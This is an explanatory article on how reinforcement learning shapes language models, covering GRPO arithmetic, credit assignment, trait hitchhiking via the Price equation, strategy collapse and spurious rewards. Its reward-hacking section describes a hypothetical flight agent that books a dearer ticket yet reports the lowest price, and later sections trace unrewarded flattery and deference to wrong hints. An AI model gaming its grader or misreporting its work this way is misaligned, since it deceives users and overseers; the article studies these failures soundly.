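# How reinforcement shapes the behaviour of AI models, and how it teaches the wrong lessons

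## What happens when an AI model is reinforced?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Researchers long used it mainly for games and robots. Since about 2022, developers have also used it to train the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and since late 2024 they have relied on it heavily to make those models better at long problems in mathematics and programming.

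A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. These probabilities depend on the text and on a very large collection of numbers in the network, called parameters. To write, the model draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training changes the parameters, which changes the probabilities.

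### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. At each position in the text, the training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with only pretraining, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

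Part of that difference comes from a second stage, imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the text consists of requests paired with good answers, and only the tokens of the answers count towards the loss. The model learns the format of question and reply from these examples, but they include only answers to copy and none to avoid.

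In the reinforcement stage, the model writes its own answers to each request, usually several, instead of being given one. The training algorithm then pushes it towards the answers that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

Real pipelines are more complicated than this. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, went through the stages once, with roughly 10,000 examples to imitate and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, was trained by imitation, then a long run of reinforcement, then imitation again on about 800,000 samples, then more reinforcement. Several recipes from 2026 first train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement (Kimi K3 had nine), and then train one final model to match them. Reinforcement took about 5 per cent of R1's computing time, by Lambert's count, and its share at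 the leading developers has grown since.

### Policy, episode, grader

Much of the vocabulary comes from animal psychology. Edward Thorndike developed the law of effect from his experiments with cats in puzzle boxes. According to this law, an animal tends to repeat actions that had a satisfying result. B. F. Skinner later trained animals by "shaping", which means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour he wanted. The analogy does not extend to satisfaction, because a language model's reward in training is a number in a formula that changes its parameters, not something it enjoys. The number does not normally appear in the model's input.

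A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In Lambert's simplest example, a thermostat, the situation is the room's temperature and the actions are turning the heater on or off. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token or, in larger units, the whole answer. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from prompt to final result. In a chat, that means one question and one reply. For a programming agent, it may include hundreds of commands and their output. The *reward* is the score given after the episode, and the *grader* is whatever produces that score.

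Two kinds of grader dominate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

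If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Once trained, the reward model provides the scores during reinforcement, so the policy is trained on predicted human approval, which can differ from actual approval.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result. For a mathematics problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A pleasing but wrong answer is much less likely to be rewarded by this program than by a reward model, but the program checks only what it was written to check.

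RLHF usually adds a brake. Pushed too far against a reward model, a policy can drift into repeated text, sudden changes of language or strings of special characters, and the usual remedy is a cost for moving away from an earlier version of the model, the reference. The algorithm then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the current policy, π_ref the reference, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In practice the algorithm estimates it from the answers the model has just written, as the average of log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer). An answer whose probability has risen from 5 to 20 per cent contributes log 4, about 1.39. The penalty is therefore heaviest where the new policy favours something that the old one would hardly ever have written, and β sets its price. Many developers of reasoning models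 have dropped this KL penalty, Lambert notes, partly because program-checked rewards seemed less prone to this kind of breakdown and partly to let the model move further from its starting point.

### The update rule

Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x, and R(y) for the reward of that answer. The quantity to increase is the average reward:

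J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(y)

Nobody can compute this sum, because the possible answers are far too many to list. An identity from calculus offers a way round: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With that substitution, the direction in which average reward rises fastest becomes

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)

This is again an average over the model's answers, so a few sampled answers are enough for a rough estimate. The grader can be anything that returns a number, even a test suite, which can't be differentiated.

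Most algorithms replace the raw reward with the *advantage* A, which measures how much better an attempt scored than the average attempt at the same task. The policy-gradient rule in its common form is then

Δθ ∝ A · ∇log π_θ(y | x)

The update moves the parameters in the direction that makes an answer more probable if its reward beat the average, and in the opposite direction if it fell short, in proportion to the gap. Subtracting a fixed average from every reward doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1 and no update can raise every one of them. But it greatly reduces the noise, and it lets the model learn from failed answers. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, a failed answer contributes nothing because its gradient is multiplied by zero, whereas with advantages, the update makes that answer less probable.

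The rule acts directly only on answers that the model produced. The grader's verdict enters the update as a single multiplier, without the reasons behind it.

### One update, worked through

The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the average. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, trains an additional neural network to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without that network: it samples several answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer i is

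A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question four times, and a checker scores the answers 1, 0, 0 and 0. The scores have a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers the probability of the other three, giving each wrong answer a third of the weight of the correct one.

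| Correct answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

(The value 0.433 assumes division by the number of answers, as in the formula that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) prints. Dividing by one fewer, another common convention, gives 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. The signs do not change.)

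In the top and bottom rows, all four answers score the same. Every reward then equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question, whether its answers were all right or all wrong. The formula would also require dividing zero by zero, which is one reason *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) adds a small stabilising constant to the standard deviation. According to Lambert, many developers avoid such questions by testing the starting model beforehand and keeping only the problems that it solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The training set-up in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects answers with nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full.

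Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same reward. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds, for example, it gets an advantage of +3.87. For this reason, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to leave out the division. Lambert sees a drawback in that, since a hard question that the model answered correctly only once may be especially worth learning from.

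These algorithms also limit the size of each step, so that one lucky batch of answers can't drastically change the policy. They often take several small steps on the same batch, and they track the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction the advantage pushes it, the token stops contributing to the update.

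### Which tokens get the credit?

An answer may be thousands of tokens long but receive only one score. Working out how much each token contributed to that score is called *credit assignment*, and GRPO does little to solve this problem. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the advantage multiplies the whole sum. Every token in the answer with an advantage of +1.73 therefore gets the same +1.73, whether or not it helped.

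Suppose the arithmetic question from before asked for 17 × 24. The winning attempt opens with a remark about how interesting the problem is, multiplies 17 by 20 and gets 350, starts over by another route, reaches 408 and adds a cheerful closing line. The update strengthens the remark, the slip, the second route and the closing line. One of the losing attempts does everything properly until it miscopies the last digit, and the update weakens all of it, including the sound steps. Standard GRPO also averages over the length of each answer, so a token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is weakened a tenth as much as a token in a wrong answer of 100.

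This is *outcome reward*, in which the grader scores only the end result. It works because of repetition. Over many thousands of attempts, a correct multiplication appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so it becomes more likely overall, while a phrase unrelated to success is pushed up about as often as down. Averaging cannot remove a habit that correlates with success without causing it, and such a habit can spread along with the skill. PPO's extra network is meant to improve on this by predicting, at each token, how the attempt will end. A developer can also pay for a grader that scores the intermediate steps, but both methods introduce errors of their own.

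### How much can one score teach?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how little information this signal carries. He measures it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely. He estimates that a model training on long chains of reasoning gains less than one bit for every 10,000 tokens it writes. The comparable upper limit in the later part of pretraining is about 3 bits per token.

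The estimate assumes that episodes are longer than 10,000 tokens and that the grader returns only pass or fail. Laboratories rarely publish episode lengths, so Ord based the first assumption on DeepSeek-R1, whose first version used about 12,000 tokens on competition mathematics problems and whose May 2025 version used about 23,000. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 25 per cent, as in the worked example, it carries 0.81 bits, and at 1 per cent it carries 0.08. For agents whose tasks take a million tokens, the maximum falls to about a millionth of a bit per token.

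Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what the training signal could convey, and that models may learn less than this in both pretraining and reinforcement. Graders that award partial credit could raise the limit. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether a proof holds is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. Reinforcement has produced large gains in mathematics and programming despite the low limit, so the limit is a poor guide to how much a model can improve. It is more useful for showing how little a single score can rule out. An attempt that passes after 10,000 tokens could have passed for many different reasons, and the update does not distinguish between them.

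### Two ways to learn the wrong lesson

The most familiar failure is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grader or the task instead of doing what the developers intended. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective, which the developers want but cannot measure directly, from the proxy reward, which the grader computes. In their terms, reward hacking occurs when training makes the model more likely to give answers that raise the proxy reward and lower the true objective.

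An agent might be told to book the cheapest flight that meets a traveller's needs. The grader compares the price in the agent's closing report with the lowest price on offer, but never checks the receipt. In some attempts, the agent books a more expensive flight and reports the lowest price anyway. Those attempts score 1, so training strengthens that behaviour. The agent ends up reliably reporting the lowest price, whichever ticket it buys.

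*Goal misgeneralisation* does not require such a flaw. It is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of an aim that matched the intended one only in training. Suppose the same agent has a grader that does check the receipt, and awards 1 if the ticket is the cheapest suitable one and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that in every training task, the cheapest suitable flight was the earliest of the day. The rules "buy the cheapest" and "buy the earliest" would then always get full marks. If the agent learns the second rule, it will still search timetables, fill in forms and pay correctly, but it will book the earliest flight even when a later suitable one is cheaper.

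The two agents' training records differ. The first agent was already buying the wrong tickets during training, and anyone who compared receipts with reports would have found out. The second agent's records contain only correct bookings. The literature uses the terms for these failures loosely; Wang and colleagues, for example, list goal misgeneralisation among the terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. This looseness causes practical problems because the two agents need different fixes. A grader that checks receipts fixes the first agent but doesn't help the second, which already had that grader and needed some training tasks in which the cheap flight left in the afternoon.

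## Which behaviours spread during training, and which fade?

Both flight agents picked up a habit that earned a high score. Other behaviours spread without raising the score, because they tend to appear in the same answers as behaviours that do raise it. Traits can spread this way in animal breeding too. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

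Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) argue in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that reinforcement has the same kind of side effect on language models. They define a *trait* as any measurable property of a model's outputs or inner workings, such as flattery, length or the habit of checking an answer. A *hitchhiker trait* becomes more or less common because training changes the probability of answers that have it, even though the reward does not explicitly target the trait.

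### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that gives the change in a population's average for some trait, such as tail length, when natural selection acts on a generation. Soubki and colleagues arrive at the same equation by starting from a model in training. It needs four quantities:

- P_t(x, y) is the probability, at training step t, of meeting prompt x and getting answer y.
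- s_t(x, y) is the trait score of that prompt and answer. For flattery it could be 1 if the answer flatters and 0 if it doesn't.
- T_t is the trait level, the average of s_t over all prompts and answers, weighted by their probabilities.
- ω_t(x, y) = P_{t+1}(x, y) / P_t(x, y) is the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that prompt and answer.

Write E for an average taken with the old probabilities P_t. The average of ω_t is then exactly 1, because multiplying every old probability by its factor gives the new probabilities, and those add up to 1. (This assumes that no answer goes from impossible to possible in one step.) The new trait level is an average over the new probabilities, which the factor turns into an average over the old ones:

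T_{t+1} = E[ω_t s_{t+1}]

Now split the new trait score into the old score plus its change, s_{t+1} = s_t + Δs_t, and subtract the old level:

ΔT_t = E[ω_t s_t] − E[s_t] + E[ω_t Δs_t]

Since E[ω_t] = 1, the first two terms equal E[ω_t s_t] − E[ω_t] E[s_t], which is the definition of a covariance. The result is

ΔT_t = Cov(ω_t, s_t) + E[ω_t Δs_t]

The first term, *selection*, is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to become more probable. The second, *transmission*, measures how the same answer's trait score changes from one step to the next. Transmission is zero for a trait that a reader can judge from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same reply is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait measured inside the network, since training may change how the network represents a concept.

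### Flattery that nobody rewarded

Suppose a model has eight equally likely answers to a question, four correct and four wrong. Three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones flatter the user. The grader checks only correctness, and one training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8.

| Kind of answer | Number | Share at the start | After one update | After two |
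|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, flattering | 3 | 37.5% | 45% | 51.9% |
| Correct, plain | 1 | 12.5% | 15% | 17.3% |
| Wrong, flattering | 1 | 12.5% | 10% | 7.7% |
| Wrong, plain | 3 | 37.5% | 30% | 23.1% |
| All flattering | 4 | 50% | 55% | 59.6% |

The covariance gives the same rise. The average of ω times s is (3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 8 = 0.55. Subtracting the product of their separate averages, 1 × 0.5, leaves 0.05, or five percentage points.

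In the second update, multiplying by 1.2 and 0.8 again would make the probabilities add up to 1.04, because correct answers are now more common. Dividing both multipliers by 1.04 keeps their ratio the same and gives factors of about 1.15 and 0.77. Flattery then gains only 4.6 points. Its gains keep shrinking as it approaches a ceiling of 75 per cent, the share of correct answers that flatter. Every update raises flattering and plain correct answers by the same factor, and lowers the flattering wrong answer by the same factor as the other wrong ones.

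If the proportions were reversed, with one flattering answer among the correct ones and three among the wrong ones, the share of flattering answers would fall to 45 per cent after one update and then approach 25 per cent. If each group had two flattering answers, the share would not change.

### Testing the equation

The Price equation follows from its definitions, so no experiment on a language model could refute it. Experiments can still show how large the selection term gets in practice, and whether a manageable number of sampled answers is enough to estimate it.

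Soubki and colleagues began with a simulation small enough that nothing had to be estimated. Their policy was a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each answer had a randomly drawn hidden quality, and higher quality made reward more likely. Each answer also either had or lacked a trait that was not used to calculate the reward. One setting, γ, controlled how the trait correlated with quality, and another controlled how common the trait was at the start. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when γ was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward was identical in every run. A trait that no answer in the table had could not spread, so the starting model matters.

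The next experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 by choosing from four options. The prompt included a hint, which was a remark that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run, and a control run had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. The researchers repeated every condition three times.

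With four options, a blind guess is right 25 per cent of the time, so a hint with the same accuracy carries no information. Following a hint that is right half the time doubles a guesser's score. A hint that is right only 10 per cent of the time is slightly useful as a warning, since each of the other three options is then right 30 per cent of the time.

To measure how much the model deferred to hints, the researchers showed it 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. If the correct option is B, for example, the hints might be D and A. The measure is how often the model answers D when the hint is D, minus how often it answers D when the hint is A. The subtraction corrects for the fact that a weak model may choose D for reasons unrelated to the hint, such as a common multiplication mistake.

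Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. This happened even in the 50 per cent condition, where half of the training hints were wrong and following those earned no reward. When only 10 or 25 per cent of the hints were right, or there were none, hints had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price equation estimates, summed over the run, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means that the model follows every wrong hint.

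Floppy ears contributed nothing to a fox's tameness, but following a hint that is right three times in four does raise the score of a model that is poor at arithmetic. Hint-following meets the definition of a hitchhiker trait, because hints are not part of the reward formula, but it is better described as a shortcut. Only the simulation isolates a trait that spreads without contributing to reward, because the trait was designed to have no influence on it. The covariance can't distinguish the two cases, since it measures only whether a trait goes with rising probability, whatever the cause.

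In the third experiment, the researchers trained a different model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, on school-level word problems and tracked its internal features. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only some texts. Out of 32,768 features, they followed 15: the five that correlated most strongly with correct answers before training, the five that correlated most strongly with wrong ones, and five that correlated with neither. To keep transmission at zero, they measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the later layers, so any given text always produced the same activity at layer 12.

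Over 20 updates, the first five features generally became more active and the second five less active, while the neutral ones ended near where they started. The predicted and measured changes from one update to the next had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. A slope of 1 would mean that the two were equal in size on average.

The features had mostly stopped changing by the third to fifth update, although the model kept improving at the problems. With transmission fixed at zero, a flat trait level means that the covariance had dropped to about zero, so the later improvement must have come from differences between answers that these features no longer tracked. Correlations measured before training predicted the direction in which a feature would move fairly well, but not how far or for how long.

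### What a covariance leaves out

ω_t compares the new model's probabilities with the old model's, so nobody can calculate it until the training step is over. The equation can therefore account for a change only after it has happened. To forecast a whole run, a developer would also need a rule for how the covariance changes from step to step, and Soubki and colleagues leave that problem open.

Their models are also small by current standards, and their training runs are short. Larger models bring a practical difficulty because the factor for a whole answer is the product of the factors for its tokens. Over thousands of tokens, this product can become very large or very small, and a few sampled answers may then dominate the estimate. Multiple-choice arithmetic questions barely test for this problem. The researchers concede that freezing a network's early layers would be impractical in most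 commercial training. They suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, but they did not test this.

The covariance also combines the effects of everything that changes an answer's probability, since ω_t reflects the reward, a KL penalty, the limit on step size, the averaging over answer length, and luck in sampling. If a model's answers get longer during training, the selection term measures by how much, but to stop the growth, a developer needs to know whether it comes from the reward for correct answers or from the way GRPO spreads the penalty for wrong answers over their tokens.

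*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on several reinforcement pipelines. The paper is by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The Price equation attributes a change to selection as a whole, while Apollo Research wants to trace it to particular pressures, so that developers can act on whatever is making a misaligned trait spread. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and measurements would give both sides something to check.

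### Why good methods can fade too

A trait can accompany high reward and still fade, because the selection term depends on the change in probability and not directly on the reward. This happens to methods of solving a problem when one is more common than another.

Suppose a model has three ways to answer a question. Methods A and B always give the right answer, and method C never does. At the start the model uses A half the time, B an eighth of the time and C for the rest. In a table like the one in the simulation, each option has a number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that number. The advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero, which reduces the update to a simple form:

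new logit = old logit + (η / G) × (sum of the advantages of the samples that used this method)

Here η is the learning rate and G is the number of answers in the group. In a typical group of eight, A appears four times, B once and C three times. Every correct answer has an advantage of +0.77, so A's logit gets four pushes of that size and B's gets one. If the learning rate is 0.8 and every group exactly matches the current probabilities, the shares change as follows.

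| Updates | Method A (always right) | Method B (always right) | Method C (always wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 63.6% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 11.6% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 9.1% | 6.4% |

Method B never fails, but its probability falls from the second update onwards. Most of the probability that C loses goes to A, because A receives most of the credit, and soon A also grows at B's expense. The shift slows as wrong answers become rare, because when all eight answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also discusses "rich-get-richer dynamics" while examining how much the result of training depends on the starting model.

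A table treats every answer as independent. In a neural network, all answers share the same parameters, so an update on one answer changes the others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use this to define what a strategy is. Let U_i be the gradient of the log-probability of answer i. Under the policy-gradient rule, an update on answer j, with advantage A_j, moves the parameters by η A_j U_j. To a first approximation, the log-probability of answer i then changes by

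η A_j (U_i · U_j)

Rewarding one answer also strengthens the other if the product U_i · U_j is positive, weakens it if the product is negative, and has little effect on it if the product is near zero. Huang and colleagues count two answers as the same strategy when they strengthen each other and respond in nearly the same way to updates on all the other answers.

The definition matches what a mathematics teacher would call a method, even though it makes no reference to meaning. Huang and colleagues took correct solutions to competition problems, written by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and had another model sort them by method. Solutions that used the same method strengthened each other far more than solutions that used different methods, which had little effect on each other or weakened each other.

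Shared parameters also remove the limit in the flattery example, where flattery could not exceed 75 per cent because each answer rose or fell on its own score. In a real network, an update that strengthens a flattering correct answer may strengthen flattering answers in general, including wrong ones.

### When too few strategies remain

In long runs of reinforcement with program-checked rewards, accuracy can climb for a while and then drop abruptly. Huang and colleagues observed this in two model families, Qwen and Phi, under five training recipes: GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with either of two penalties for moving away from a reference model.

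Their explanation has two parts. First, they prove that under GRPO and the two variants, after a short initial period, nearly all the probability for a given question ends up on a single strategy. The proof assumes long answers and a very small learning rate (for example, 1,000 tokens and one in a million), as is usual in practice. It also assumes that accuracy stays above zero and below 100 per cent. The result holds with high probability, so there should be some runs in which this doesn't happen.

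Reliance on one strategy could be harmless if the model had merely dropped its worse methods. The second part of the explanation is an argument that it needs more than a few. For a test set of N questions with varied answers, Huang and colleagues show that the number of usable strategies must grow at least in proportion to

m × N^(accuracy − γ)

where m is the smallest number of strategies that the starting model had for any question, and γ is a small allowance for answers that happen to fit a different question. With 500 questions and γ close to zero, the last factor is about 12 at an accuracy of 40 per cent and about 144 at 80 per cent. If training keeps reducing the number of strategies while accuracy requires many, at some point accuracy has to give way.

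Huang and colleagues tested the second result on models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and all of them had at least the required number of strategies. This is weak support, because the formula gives the minimum only up to an unknown constant, so the minimum is easy to meet. Their probes of models during training test the explanation more directly. Different ways of reasoning became harder and harder to elicit with prompts, which would not happen if the model had only stopped using them by default.

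A KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from the starting model, but it can still let one strategy displace the others. For a fixed reward per strategy, the best policy under such a penalty gives each strategy a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β), where R is the strategy's average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two strategies start out equally likely, and one earns 0.1 more reward than the other. At β = 0.1, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely. At β = 0.01, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely, and the other almost disappears. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that the penalty cannot preserve the lower-reward strategies once the gap in reward is large enough relative to β. Raising β would preserve them, but it would also limit the improvement that training is meant to produce.

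The paper also proposes a warning signal that takes little compute to calculate during training. It uses the gradient of each answer's log-probability with respect to the scores from which the network computes its token probabilities. For a group of answers, the signal is the squared length of the sum of these gradients, divided by the sum of their squared lengths. It is about 1 when the answers are largely unrelated, and equals the number of answers when all the gradients are identical. In a GRPO run, the signal passed the alarm level of 1.013 early, well before accuracy fell.

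If losing alternative strategies causes the collapse, preserving them should prevent it. Huang and colleagues tested this with a method called Mesh Learning. Another language model writes short descriptions of several approaches to each training question, without calculations or answers, and the model in training attempts the question with each approach. An extra term in the training objective restrains any approach that is pulling ahead of the others. On problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, every comparison run eventually collapsed, but Mesh Learning did not. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, it beat the comparison methods by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi. The stability fits their explanation well, but the higher scores are harder to interpret because the descriptions may also have introduced approaches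 the model would not have found on its own.

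## Does reinforcement create new behaviour or select from what is there?

Reinforcement acts on answers the model has written, so it cannot directly strengthen a behaviour that never appears in the model's attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, but some behaviours are so unlikely that in practice they never appear during training. If the right kind of solution has a probability of one in a million and the model makes 80 attempts at the problem during training, the chance that it appears even once is about one in 12,500.

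Reinforcement can still produce new behaviour by combining existing habits. Suppose that checking a result and switching to a second method each appear independently in one answer out of 100, so both appear together in one out of 10,000. If training on easy problems rewards each habit separately until it appears in half of all answers, a quarter of answers will contain both. The combination is then common enough for training on harder problems to reward it.

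Small steps can have the same effect. If a problem takes 20 correct decisions and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on other problems raises that rate to 90 per cent, it succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts. Training has then made a solution that the model almost never produced fairly common, using only decisions it already made often. The dispute is over how often real training runs have this effect, and how often they only raise the probability of complete solutions that the model already produced now and then.

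### Giving the untrained model more attempts

One attempt per problem can't settle the matter, because a model that fails once might succeed on the fiftieth try. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore used *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared trained models with their base models, meaning the same models before reinforcement. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

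pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 per cent of the time but never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, average of A and B | Trained model, average of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the ninth.

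Yue and colleagues found such crossing curves in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, all trained with GRPO on correctness alone. With 128 attempts at each problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva benchmark than its trained counterpart. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell, which is consistent with the loss of strategies described earlier. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

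With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Luck is less of a concern in the programming results, because a guess will hardly ever pass a whole test suite.

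Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens of a text. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was as low as on its own more typical answers, and they take this as evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. This evidence is weaker than the curves because it comes from two problems with 16 answers each, and because perplexity is an average over all tokens. An answer can have low perplexity even if it depends on one decision that the base model would almost never make.

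By contrast, a Qwen model trained to copy solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k tested. Reinforcement can only reward text the model writes itself, but copying trains it on text it would not have written. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether, with much more training, a reinforced model would eventually overtake its base model.

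### Habits that some models already have

If reinforcement mostly selects, two models with different starting habits should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

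Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of similar size, started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of training with PPO, Qwen scored about 60 per cent and Llama about 30. Before training, Qwen already checked its intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches far more often than Llama did. It also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often.

The researchers then gave Llama these habits by training it to imitate examples written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when all the examples reached wrong answers, provided they contained the habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder tokens left it at about 30 to 35 per cent, so length alone did not help.

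Reinforcement also selected among the habits. When the examples contained all four, training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. But the latter two persisted when each was paired only with backtracking, which suggests that whether a habit persists depends on which other habits are present.

The experiment shows that a weak result from reinforcement may be due to the starting model rather than the reward. It used one game and two small models, so it doesn't prove that every model needs these habits before reinforcement.

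### Rewards by coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the useful information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4 per cent before this training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
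| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, since the model gave them often, so rewarding them may have strengthened mostly sound reasoning. Random rewards are harder to explain, because even if most of the rewarded answers were right, most of the penalised ones would be too, and the advantages average out to zero.

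Much of the gain coincided with an increase in what the researchers call code reasoning, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a Python program in its answer and predicts the output without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65 per cent of its answers. It was right in 60.9 per cent of those and 28 per cent of the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code reasoning eventually rose to 95.6 per cent. Forcing the untrained model to begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

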